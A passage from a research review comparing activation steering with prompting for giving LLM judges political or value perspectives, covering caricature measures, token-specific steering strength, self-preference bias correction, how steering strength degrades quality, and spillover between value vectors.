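The table compares effects on seven-point scales. For people and the prompted model, the effect is the difference from a comparison task in which they wrote about a morning routine or about being in control. For the steered model, it is the difference from the same questionnaire without steering.

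| Measure | People | Writing prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude (strength 2.5) | 0.81 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Feeling morally uplifted (2.5) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Concern for others (2.5) | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Loss of control (strength 1.8) | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.11 |
| Fatigue (1.8) | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Desire for predictability (1.8) | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

In the gratitude experiment, steering came closer to the human results on the first two measures, and the prompt came closer on the third. This comparison favors steering, because the steering strength used, 2.5, was the best of four. In the control experiment, the prompt was closer on all three measures, and even the weakest steering produced more than three times the human effect on the sense of control.

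Fan mainly looked for the strength at which steering matches the effect of the writing prompt, rather than the strength at which it matches people's responses. For gratitude, this was about 2.7. Interpolation between the tested strengths gives a score of about 4.8 for feeling uplifted at that strength, compared with 3.7 after the writing task. So a strength that is right for one measure can be far too high for a closely related one. Similarly, the strength chosen for a judge might suit answers on taxation but exaggerate the perspective on immigration, so a developer should check it on topics that weren't used to choose it.

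Reversing a vector is also unreliable. At −2.5, the gratitude vector had no dependable effect on any measure. A developer who has built a conservative judge can't assume that reversing its vector will produce an equally good progressive one.

The study also shows why the steered and unsteered models should be compared on the same prompt. Leaving out the writing task raised fatigue from 2.21 to 2.65, as much as writing about a loss of control did. Without an unsteered run that also left out the task, this increase would have looked like an effect of the vector.

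The vectors worked here despite the long personal descriptions. These descriptions probably conflicted less with the steering than the extravert's did, since general traits don't determine how grateful a person feels at the moment. A rubric that covers clarity and relevance but not politics might likewise conflict little with a political vector.

### Strength that varies from token to token

A prompt and a steering vector both change a model's activations, but they spread the change differently across tokens. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran the same response through a model with and without the steering instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

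Their alternative calculates a separate strength for each token:

h' = h + αλ(h)v

λ(h) = max(0, w·h + c)

As before, v is the steering vector and α is the overall strength. The weights w and the constant c determine λ, which sets how strongly the method acts on each activation. For example, let w = (1, 0), c = −1, v = (0, 1) and α = 1. The activation (3, 1) gets λ = 2 and moves to (3, 3). For the activation (0.5, 1), the computed value is negative, so λ is 0 and the activation doesn't change. Constant steering would have moved both by the same amount.

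Heyman and Vandeputte trained v, w and c to make the steered activations as similar as possible to those under the prompt, using only responses in which the prompt had worked. They then steered three models toward evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table gives the average trait score, from 0 to 100, with the steering strength adjusted so that the text was as coherent as it was with the prompt.

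| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector, token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
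| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

In one-layer steering, varying the strength by token closed 28% to 54% of the remaining gap between a trained constant vector and the prompt. Varying the strength isn't essential, however, because trained constant vectors in all layers also came close to the prompt or beat it. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of a constant vector to the right tokens. The plain mean difference in one layer, which many of the studies above used, did far worse than the other methods. Some of steering's losses to prompting may therefore come from using a weak version of steering.

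Prompting still worked better than steering on formatting instructions in three of four models, even when the researchers used token-specific steering strengths in all layers. A single steering vector can't express a detail such as the number of sections to write.

Token-specific strength is also attractive for judges because it could change how they rank two separately scored answers. A constant push just before the output can't do this, but if λ depends on what the judge has read, the push can be larger for one answer than for the other. Training a token-specific λ would require a prompted judge whose verdicts already agree with the group's, since the method would otherwise copy the prompt's mistakes.

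### Consistency

These studies measure how the results of steering and prompting change with strength, format and context. None of them reworded the same questions and counted how often steered and prompted answers changed.

Steering gives steadier control over intensity than prompting does. Banayeeanzade and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B express emotions such as anger and joy. Prompting for high instead of medium intensity raised the share of written answers with the target emotion only from 74.6% to 77.5%. Increasing the strength of a steering vector in two middle layers from 3 to 5 raised that share from 50.3% to 74.5%. So a developer who wants a moderately conservative judge may find it easier to adjust a vector than to reword a prompt.

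Steering with a fixed vector also removes one source of variation, the wording of the instruction that assigns the perspective. Heyman and Vandeputte compared Llama-3.2-3B's activations under different instructions to be sycophantic. From layer 10 on, the activations differed more between two equivalent instructions than between the researchers' best steering method and the instruction it imitated. A steered judge could still react to the wording of the question or the order of the answers.

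Prompting worked more consistently than steering across formats. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' tests, a prompt with examples produced the target emotion in all multiple-choice answers and in up to 87.3% of written ones. Steering results depended on which layers received the vector. Steering two middle layers produced the emotion in 98.6% of multiple-choice answers and 74.5% of written ones, while steering every layer produced it in only 33.8% of multiple-choice answers but 92.4% of written ones, and made the text much less fluent. Frising and Balcells's vectors worked in multiple choice but had little visible effect on written answers.

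A prompt can even make a model more consistent in other respects. In the Norwegian study, Qwen3-8B passed the control questions with a probability of 99% when 6 was the highest rating, but only about 30% when the scale was reversed. A prompt describing an ordinary Norwegian raised the second figure to about 98%. In the other two models, reversing the scale roughly halved the distance to the Norwegian average, about as much as the persona did. Andersen and Dichas didn't run the steered models with the reversed scale.

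Combining steering and prompting usually helps if they push in the same direction. The table gives the percentage of formatting instructions that models followed in Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments, as checked by a program. They steered one layer and set the strength separately for each token.

| Model | Steering | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 62.8 | 72.5 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.9 | 66.8 | 83.2 |
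| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 61.8 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.1 | 85.7 | 93.1 |

Even a trained constant vector in one layer raised the prompt's results by 6 to 16 points, although it had almost no effect by itself in three of the models. This result and the gains for personal values make it worth testing a judge that combines prompting and steering. The prompt could state the group's positions and exceptions, and the vector could make the judge follow them more reliably. The test should include questions on which the prompted judge gives inconsistent verdicts, because its verdicts on other questions may already be too consistent for steering to improve.

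## Whether steering turns a perspective into a caricature

A vector that makes a judge follow a perspective more reliably could also make it follow that perspective too strongly. A judge steered toward conservatism might mark down every progressive answer, even those many conservatives would accept. No published study appears to have measured this in a steered judge. The available evidence comes from models that wrote texts, answered questionnaires or guessed what partisans think.

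### The origin of the idea

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed a way to measure how far language models produce caricatures when researchers use them as stand-ins for survey respondents and social media users. Its definition comes from writing about drawn caricatures. A caricature exaggerates features that really distinguish its subject from others, so a portrait that is wrong in every respect doesn't count as one.

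They had GPT-4 write forum comments as 15 personas, including a conservative, a liberal and an unspecified "person". The topics ranged from health to abortion, with 100 comments for each combination. After checking that a classifier could tell a persona's comments from those of the unspecified person, they placed the comments on an axis that runs from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona:

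exaggeration = (c − c_T) / (c_P − c_T)

Here c measures how close the comments are to the persona end of the axis, c_T is c for the unspecified person's comments on the topic, and c_P is c for the persona's comments when the prompt names no topic. Suppose a conservative's comments on health have c = 0.1, c_T is −0.2 and c_P is 0.3. The score is (0.1 + 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, so the comments are 60% of the way from being about health to being about conservatism.

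The conservative persona was among the five most exaggerated, both on the forum and in simulated interviews. On the forum, personas were most exaggerated on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships, and the difference between these and controversial topics was largest for the conservative and liberal personas. If judges behave similarly, caricature may be worst on answers that have little to do with politics.

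The score compares GPT-4's comments only with its other comments, since no real conservatives wrote any. It also misses some stereotypes. When the prompt named no topic, GPT-4 had women praise a new vacuum cleaner, yet the "woman" persona scored low.

### Two simple measures for a judge

A steered judge could caricature conservatives and progressives by exaggerating the gap between their verdicts. It could also show too little disagreement within each camp, or give partisan verdicts on issues that the camp's members don't treat as partisan. The two ratios below illustrate how to measure the gap and the disagreement, but they are not established tests.

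gap ratio = judge's left-right gap / human left-right gap

variance ratio = judge's variance within a camp / human variance within that camp

In this invented example, four readers from each camp rate an answer that favours stricter border enforcement. The judge rates the same answer four times with each perspective, sampling each rating from its output probabilities.

| Raters | Ratings | Mean | Variance |
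|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative readers | 9, 8, 6, 5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Progressive readers | 6, 5, 3, 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Judge steered right | 9, 9, 8, 8 | 8.5 | 0.25 |
| Judge steered left | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The judge's gap is 6 points and the readers' gap is 3, so the gap ratio is 2. The variance ratio is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1 in each camp. The judge matches the readers on which camp scores the answer higher, but it doubles the difference between the camps and removes most of the disagreement within them.

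Neither ratio is enough by itself. A judge can reach a variance ratio of 1 by answering more randomly. The gap ratio can be undefined for neutral answers. For example, if both camps rate an answer about a dripping tap 7 on average, the human gap is zero, and the developer should report the judge's gap in points instead.

The human ratings should come from the people the judge is meant to represent, because outsiders may share the caricature. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products, while Republicans were much more accurate about Democrats. Chatbots playing members of the two parties also expressed more extreme views than the real partisans. Democrats asked to rate a steered conservative judge might therefore accept an exaggerated one as realistic.

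### Exaggeration and sameness in prompted personas

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, used a relative of the gap ratio. They asked six models, by now old, to place the Republican and Democratic parties on scales from the American National Election Studies, such as one running from government health insurance (1) to private insurance (7). They compared these guesses with where party supporters placed themselves, using

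predicted R = R + γ(R − D)

where R and D are the real averages for Republicans and Democrats. A positive γ means exaggeration. If R is 5 and D is 3, a γ of 0.89 predicts 6.78 for Republicans.

The average γ was 0.44 for people who made the same guesses, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini. All six models exaggerated more than people did, though γ varied greatly from question to question. The wording may explain part of the exaggeration, because the guesses were about "the Republican Party", whose platform may be further right than its average supporter. But the wording would affect people and models alike, so it doesn't explain why the models exaggerated more. The exaggeration was usually smaller on a moral questionnaire, where one model understated the difference.

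Prompted models don't always exaggerate. In Hoq and Weninger's headline-rating experiment, GPT-5.2's partisan gap was 86% as large as people's. Rating headlines is more like judging than placing parties on a scale is.

Disagreement within a camp is harder to reproduce. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey and compared the personas' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. The profiles explained 19% of the variance in the respondents' answers. In the models' answers, the variation produced by the profiles equaled 62% of the human variance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini.

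These figures give rough versions of the two ratios. The square root of 0.62/0.19 is about 1.8, so Gemini's answers differed between profiles about 1.8 times as much as people's did, compared with about 1.6 times for GPT-5-mini. Among people with the same profile, the variance ratio was about a third for Gemini and a fifth for GPT-5-mini. Asking again didn't restore the missing variety, since variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that their profiles don't explain.

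More recent models have the same problem. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-sol answer eight policy questions as 640 simulated Korean citizens, each with a sex, age, education, region and life story. On work and family policy, all the personas took the side that 61% of people in a national survey took. On housing, 98% of the personas chose the position that 53% of people chose.

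If a share p chooses one of two positions, the variance is p(1 − p). Averaged over the eight questions, the variance across the whole population is 0.094 for the personas and 0.238 for the survey, a ratio of about 0.4. The personas also varied less within groups. When they answered the original questionnaire, two personas with the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people from the same group.

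The personas often got the direction of real group differences wrong. They matched the direction of the survey's differences in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51, with 10 ties. For example, personas aged 60 and over were the least likely to prefer stricter environmental penalties, at 32%. Among real people of that age, 53% preferred them, a larger share than among people under 30. By Cheng and colleagues' definition, this is an error rather than a caricature, because a caricature has to start from a real difference. A judge that gets the direction wrong would have a negative gap ratio, and averaging it with positive ratios from other topics could hide the error.

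Adding life stories to the demographic facts didn't help. The average distance from the survey was 41 points with no persona, 30 with the demographic facts and 31 with the full description. The personas had no stated political views, so the results are better evidence about inferring opinions from demographics than about judging from an explicit ideology.

### Text steered along a partisan direction

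Tam gives the most vivid examples of how a partisan vector can change a model's writing. She added the direction learned from congressional tweets to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while it completed 150 politically contested prompts. The strengths ranged from 0.15 to 0.3, meaning the added vector was 15% to 30% as long as the activation itself. The table summarises five results.

| Prompt | Steered left | Steered right |
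|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would... | give every American fair and effective coverage | be "a nightmare for taxpayers" |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would... | benefit about 41 million workers | cost the average family $1,200 a year |
| Repealing Obamacare would... | be reckless | raise costs for people who are already ill |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be... | a grave threat to democracy | a power grab by Trump, though a larger court would be constitutional |
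| Bernie Sanders represents... | the progressive wing and the working class | the radical left |

Steering reversed the stance on Medicare and the minimum wage. On Sanders, it mainly changed the tone, from admiring to hostile. It also led the model to invent quotations from real public figures. Even at 0.15, the weakest setting, the attack on Medicare for All included a made-up statement attributed to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, about a tax increase of 20% to 30%.

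On repealing Obamacare, however, the model opposed repeal in both versions. It quoted a Democratic senator when steered left and cited medical charities when steered right. It was critical in both texts on the Supreme Court, and when steered right it went on to defend a larger court, which a caricature of a conservative would be unlikely to do. The steering direction evidently affected whom the model cited and how it wrote, but it did not always change the conclusion.

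Steering also changed the answers to some prompts without explicit politics. When asked for the best places to move to, the left-steered model suggested cities such as Portland and Seattle, while the right-steered model suggested cities such as Tulsa and Omaha. These answers could be partisan, even though many partisans would answer the question by thinking about jobs or house prices. But steering left and steering right produced similar answers to questions about which car to buy and how to power a home.

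These examples are mostly qualitative. Tam doesn't report how many of the 150 stances changed, or any ratings by conservatives or progressives. Real politicians also call policies nightmares, so harsh language alone doesn't prove exaggeration. The invented authorities also didn't depend entirely on a push toward one party. When she removed the partisan direction, the model began its text on the Supreme Court with a made-up byline for a real columnist.

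A judge that writes its reasoning before its score could invent a quotation and might then rely on it in its verdict, which can't happen if the judge prints only a score.

### Why a vector may exaggerate

Researchers often build vectors from opposite poles. They may contrast a committed conservative with a committed progressive to get a persona vector, and Tam's direction comes from comparing politicians from opposing parties. Neither contrast measures how far a neutral judge is from an ordinary conservative reader.

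For illustration, let 0 be a neutral position, −4 the average of the progressive examples and +4 the average of the conservative ones. The mean difference is then 8. If the effect of steering is linear, α = 1 moves a neutral judge to +8, twice as far right as the average conservative example. If ordinary conservative readers average +1.5, the α that matches them is about 0.19.

The formula h + αv does not keep activations within the range of the training examples. Outside that range, the judge may become more extreme than anyone in the data, or its later layers may receive activations unlike any they normally process and produce nonsense. The formula also pushes a judge that already agrees with conservatives on crime as far as one that starts out neutral.

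A fixed vector also pushes every topic by the same amount in the same direction. Suppose conservative readers average +3 on border patrols, 0 on road repairs and −1 on visas for farm workers, where they prefer the looser policy. A push of +2 from neutral is too small for border patrols, adds a slant on road repairs that these readers don't have, and goes in the wrong direction on visas. Changing the strength can't correct all three errors. The later layers may not respond to the vector on some topics, as Tam's questions about cars and home energy suggest, but a developer can't assume this.

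Strong steering can make a judge's answers more uniform as well as exaggerated. Suppose a judge chooses the stricter answer with 60% probability, matching the share of conservatives who choose it. The variance of its choice is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If steering adds 3 to the log odds, the probability rises to about 97% and the variance falls to about 0.03.

### Tuning the strength to a moderate position

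The best counterargument is that a developer can tune the steering strength until the judge's average verdict matches that of real conservatives, whereas the label "conservative" leaves open how conservative the judge should be. In the example with the eight readers, suppose the judge's left-right gap is 1.5 points at a strength of 1 in each direction and grows in proportion to the strength. At a strength of 2, the gap is 3 points, which matches the human gap, so the gap ratio is 1.

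*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) calls Kim and colleagues' vectors promising for positions between the political poles, but advises caution because vectors can fail outside the data used to build them. In the essays from Kim and colleagues' own study, steering strength controlled political slant only loosely. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) points to methods that avoid steering too hard by adapting the strength or using several directions.

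Prompts can also specify intensity, though less finely than steering can. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) used written personas at graded levels, from moderate to hardline. A fair comparison of the two methods should include a prompt for a moderate conservative, since the label "conservative" alone may lead the model to portray the most typical conservative.

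An experiment with prompts also shows the limits of tuning to a single target. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) turned answers to an American election survey into persona descriptions. Each persona rated its own party and the opposing one from 0 to 100. With the full descriptions, the average difference between the two ratings was 15 points larger than in the survey. Removing statements such as "You love Democrats" and "You hate Donald Trump" reduced the difference to the survey value.

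Yet the personas still attributed every good trait on a list to their own party and every bad one to the other. This changed only when the researchers also removed the statement of party membership, and by then the gap in feelings had fallen below the survey value. Adding a love or hatred of soccer to the descriptions didn't reduce the polarisation. As with Fan's gratitude vector, a setting that fits one measure can be wrong for another. A steered judge could therefore match conservatives on one topic and still caricature them on another.

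Tuning the average also doesn't restore disagreement within a political group. A panel of judges steered at different strengths, from barely to strongly conservative, could restore some of it, but if they all use the same vector, they can differ only in how far right they are. Real conservatives also disagree about which issues matter. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) addresses this in prompts by giving each persona its own value priorities, which don't have to follow party lines.

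The steering direction can also vary from person to person. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams et al., 2026) trained a small network to turn someone's survey answers into a personal steering vector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The vectors all had the same length and differed only in direction. The steered model then answered other World Values Survey questions on behalf of 848 Americans and Britons whose data was not used in training. It predicted their answers 2.6 percentage points more accurately than a prompt listing their earlier answers, though the two methods were about equal on the questions that divided people most.

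The steered model's position for each person correlated with that person's own at 0.73 along the main direction in which the vectors differed, and at 0.59 on a second questionnaire. Steering therefore doesn't have to send everyone with a similar label to the same extreme. But a correlation can't rule out caricature, because doubling everyone's distance from the centre would leave it unchanged. Comparing the spread of the model's positions with the spread of the people's would settle the question. These results also come from a model answering questionnaires for people, rather than judging texts on their behalf.

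### Steered and prompted models in the same test

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) makes the closest direct comparison, which concerns national cultures in written texts. Gemma-2-9B wrote recipes, stories and other short texts in five languages. In one condition, the prompt stated the user's country, as in "I live in Turkey". In another, the prompt omitted the country and the researchers added a vector at layer 25 with a strength of 2. They had computed this vector by comparing activations on prompts with and without the statement.

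Sameness is the average similarity between texts written for the same prompt. GPT-4o also compared pairs of texts and judged which was more stereotypical and which was more faithful to the culture, with ties allowed. The table gives the results for the country prompt first and steering second.

| Language | Similarity | Chosen as more stereotypical | Chosen as more faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.400 / 0.359 | 12.5% / 11.4% | 18.3% / 45.6% |
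| English | 0.339 / 0.286 | 40.3% / 15.6% | 14.7% / 16.4% |
| French | 0.374 / 0.352 | 19.2% / 26.7% | 16.9% / 30.6% |
| Russian | 0.312 / 0.283 | 15.8% / 8.9% | 20.6% / 25.0% |
| Turkish | 0.434 / 0.411 | 22.2% / 10.3% | 26.7% / 20.0% |

Steering produced more varied texts in every language. It also reduced stereotyping in all but French and improved faithfulness in all but Turkish. Many of these differences are small compared with the reported margins of error. For stereotyping, only the English difference clearly exceeds the margin, and for faithfulness, only the Bengali one does.

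Steering outperformed the same prompt that was used to derive the vector, so a vector taken from a prompted persona doesn't necessarily inherit all of that persona's stereotypes. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that steering did better because it changed only a late layer and only the newly generated words. This advantage may not carry over to a judge that outputs a single number, because such a judge generates almost no new words.

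Steering also had a weaker effect than the prompt. On four sets of multiple-choice questions about local names, cities and customs, it achieved only 16% to 65% of the prompt's improvement. The steered texts may have been less stereotypical partly because they were less localised.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage with a different method in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. They built each country's vector from interpretable features that were more active in statements about that country than in statements about others. Two language-model judges compared the steered texts with texts from prompts that named the country. For Gemma-2-9B, the judges preferred the steered text for faithfulness in 48% of comparisons and the prompted one in 24%; the rest were ties. Steered texts also won on the rarity of cultural references, 53% to 17%. Rarer references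 suggest that the steered texts avoided the most obvious clichés, but a model could still repeat the same rare reference in every text.

Neither experiment involved politics or steered a judge, and both used language models rather than members of the cultures to assess the texts. A test for political judges should adjust the vector and the prompt until both produce the same average gap between conservative and progressive verdicts. It could then compare how much the verdicts vary within each camp and whether neutral answers receive partisan scores. Without this adjustment, the method with the weaker effect could look more realistic only because it changes the verdicts less.

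## What steering does to judgment quality and to other values

Steering can give a judge a realistic perspective and still make it worse at judging. Steering it toward conservatism may rightly change its verdict on an essay arguing for lower taxes, but shouldn't make it miss a wrong unemployment figure in that essay.

Average agreement combines these two kinds of change. Suppose a test contains 100 pairs of answers. In 50 of them, the answers take opposite sides on a policy question, and the correct verdict is the one most conservative readers chose. In the other 50, one answer contains a factual error, and the correct verdict is the other answer.

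| Judge | Correct on policy pairs | Correct on factual pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 26 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 73% |
| Steered judge 1 | 38 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 85% |
| Steered judge 2 | 46 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 85% |

Both steered judges reach 85%, but the second one misses 11 factual errors, compared with 3 for the unsteered judge. Measuring agreement with the unsteered judge doesn't distinguish changes in policy verdicts from changes in factual ones. A judge that changes 12 verdicts of either kind agrees with the unsteered judge 88% of the time.

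### Correcting a judge's preference for its own text

The most direct evidence on damage comes from a bias that isn't political. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Llama-3.1-8B compared its own one-sentence summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5. A judge that picks its own summary isn't necessarily biased, since that summary may be better. The researchers therefore had three models from other families (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) vote on each pair, and treated the majority choice as correct. This gave three groups of verdicts:

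- illegitimate self-preference, where the judge chose its own summary but the panel preferred the other
- legitimate self-preference, where both chose the judge's summary
- unbiased agreement, where both chose the other summary

They ran every comparison in both orders and discarded pairs whose verdict changed with the order. The prompt identified the judge's own summary in the "aware" condition but not in the "unaware" condition.

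They built steering vectors in two ways. One was the mean difference between activations for unbiased and biased verdicts, taken over the last ten tokens. For the other, they started from biased verdicts and adjusted a vector v by gradient descent to minimise

−log P(other summary | v) − log(1 − P(own summary | v))

so that the judge became more likely to choose the other summary and less likely to choose its own. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the judge with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Here the preferred output was the panel's choice.

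The table shows the percentage of verdicts that each method reversed. An ideal method would reverse every verdict in the first group and none in the other two. The last column applies these rates to a hypothetical set of 100 verdicts, with 20 in the first group and 40 in each of the others, so the judge starts with 80 correct.

| Method | Illegitimate self-preference | Unbiased agreement | Legitimate self-preference | Correct out of 100 (80 before) |
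|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, aware | 97 | 20 | 93 | 54 |
| Mean difference, unaware | 97 | 23 | 87 | 55 |
| Optimised vector, aware | 23 | 83 | 78 | 20 |
| Optimised vector, unaware | 97 | 50 | 47 | 61 |
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 8 | 11 | 82 |

Despite correction rates of up to 97%, every vector would lower the total number of correct verdicts in this example. Fine-tuning corrected only about half of the biased verdicts but would raise the total slightly. It had the advantage of training on all three groups, so it could learn which verdicts to leave alone. Its results may also be inflated if the test verdicts were among the training examples.

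The prompt that warned the judge about self-preference corrected none of the biased verdicts. The paper gives figures of 88% and 100% for the other two groups, which are more likely the percentages of verdicts that stayed the same than the percentages reversed. If so, the prompt did little harm but didn't help. If they were reversal rates, the warning would have overturned every justified choice of the judge's own summary while leaving every biased verdict in place.

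The researchers suggest that the three groups correspond to different directions in the activations, or that the model represents some of them nonlinearly. A simpler explanation for the mean-difference results is that those vectors apply a constant push toward the other summary, regardless of which is better. They reversed the judge's choices of its own summary about as often when those choices were right (87% to 93%) as when they were wrong (97%), and mostly left its choices of the other summary unchanged. The optimised vector's training objective rewarded such a push, because it included no cases in which the judge's own summary was better. A conservative vector built only from examples in which the conservative answer should win could have the same defect, and would then favour conservative answers even when they contain errors.

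The 97% also depends on the panel's labels. When people checked the panel's choices, they agreed with 91% in the unbiased group and 85% in the legitimate group, but only 44% in the illegitimate group. So in more than half of the supposedly biased verdicts, people preferred the same summary as the judge, and the vectors moved the judge away from that summary.

Some apparent self-preference may reflect difficulty in judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, tested this by taking questions on which a judge's own answer was the worse one and replacing that answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge favours the replacement just as often, it isn't favouring itself. On an instruction-following benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of winning on average,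 only 7 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across 37,448 comparisons and a range of judges, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline.

### How damage grows with steering strength

Stronger steering eventually harms any model, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives how. In its simplified model, each token z has a number M(z), which is high if the token is more likely after texts that show the target concept than after contrasting texts. As the steering strength α rises, the token's probability p(z) changes at the rate

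p(z) × (M(z) − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token becomes more likely as long as its M is above this average. But steering also raises the average, so most tokens associated with the concept first gain probability and then lose it again. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining.

The same formula, applied to a judge, shows how steering can erase differences between answers. Suppose a judge can give a score of 4, 7 or 10, and a vector has M values of 0, 1 and 2 for these scores. The unsteered probabilities of the three scores are 70%, 25% and 5% for a weak answer, and 20%, 50% and 30% for a better one.

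| Steering strength | Average score, weak answer | Average score, better answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.05 | 7.30 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 6.43 | 8.60 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 8.15 | 9.39 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 9.72 | 9.91 | 0.19 |

At a steering strength of 1, both scores rise and the difference between them barely changes. At a strength of 4, the judge gives almost everything a 10. The probability that the judge gives the weak answer a 7 rises from 25% to 39% at a strength of 1, then falls to 8% at 4.

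In the theory, the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. The cost follows a different curve. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts real text, and for small α it increases by about

½Vα²

where V is the variance of M under the model's predictions, averaged over texts. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the cost. At very high strengths, the cost levels off because the steering vector outweighs everything else in the activations. The model's final rescaling step then leaves an output that depends only on the vector and no longer on the prompt. A judge in that state would give every answer the same verdict.

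The useful range of steering strengths starts where the target behaviour begins to rise steeply and ends where predictions deteriorate too far. This range may be narrow. It also varies with the text, because the probabilities of the same tokens peak at different strengths in different contexts.

The researchers checked these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, such as joy, evil and optimism. They used another language model to detect the concept in written responses, and measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. Cross-entropy was lowest near zero steering strength and levelled off at the extremes, as predicted. The curves relating steering strength to the concept's presence were mostly S-shaped, but in some cases strong steering made the model produce punctuation instead of words related to the concept.

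The paper concludes that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. It assumes that the unsteered model predicts its training text perfectly, so any change makes the predictions worse. But a judge's verdicts aren't perfect, so steering could improve them, for example by removing a bias. The result is a reason to expect strong steering to harm performance, but it doesn't prove that steering makes every judge worse.

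### Choosing a strength within a loss budget

The theory suggests choosing the steering strength in two steps. The developer first finds the highest strength at which the output doesn't break down, then looks below it for the strength that has the largest effect while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested a similar procedure on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. The models answered multiple-choice questions about their own behaviour rather than judging texts.

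Raj measured ability on three benchmarks covering academic knowledge, science and common sense. Raj accepted a steering strength if, on each benchmark, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed above −1, −3 or −5 percentage points, depending on how much loss was allowed. Raj then tested the chosen strength, unchanged, on new questions.

The effects on behaviour carried over well between the two sets of questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945. The limits on lost ability were harder to meet again. Of the settings that used any steering, only 37.5% passed both the behaviour and ability tests when the limit was a 1-point loss, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points.

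Many of the failures at the 1-point margin may reflect statistical noise rather than damage. Suppose steering changes 4% of the results on 1,500 questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the standard error of the change is √(0.04/1500), or about 0.5 points, so the lower end of the confidence interval is close to −1. A developer who wants to rule out a small loss of accuracy in a steered judge may need several thousand factual questions.

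Raj also found that some settings that passed the three benchmarks made the model worse at mathematical word problems and text prediction, abilities the selection had not protected. A general-knowledge benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether a steered judge still notices errors in the answers it evaluates.

### Why steering one value moves others

Steering can also change values that the developer meant to leave alone. This spillover can occur when the vectors for two values overlap. Let t = (1, 0) be a vector for tradition and a = (0.6, 0.8) a vector for authority, both of length 1. Their dot product is

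t·a = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

If the unit vectors for tradition and authority have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding twice the tradition vector to an activation also moves it by 1.2 along the authority vector. A judge steered toward tradition might therefore also reward answers that defend strong government, although many people who value tradition distrust strong government.

A second vector can cancel the overlap. Adding 1.5625t − 0.9375a = (1, −0.75) moves the activation by 1 along t and by 0 along a. This vector's dot product with t is 1, and its dot product with a is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

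For any number of values, the strengths are

α = G⁻¹w

where w lists the desired movement along each vector and G is the table of all dot products between the vectors, called the Gram matrix. The correction makes the added vector longer. It has length 1.25 in the example, and with an overlap of 0.94 it would need a length of about 2.9 to achieve the same movement along t. Strongly overlapping values are thus harder to separate without steering too hard.

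Some spillover is realistic. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are all linked to conservatism, so a judge that gave more weight to only one of them would be unlike a typical conservative. The vector w can allow for this by specifying several values at once, in proportions taken from the people the judge should represent.

### Two attempts to separate values

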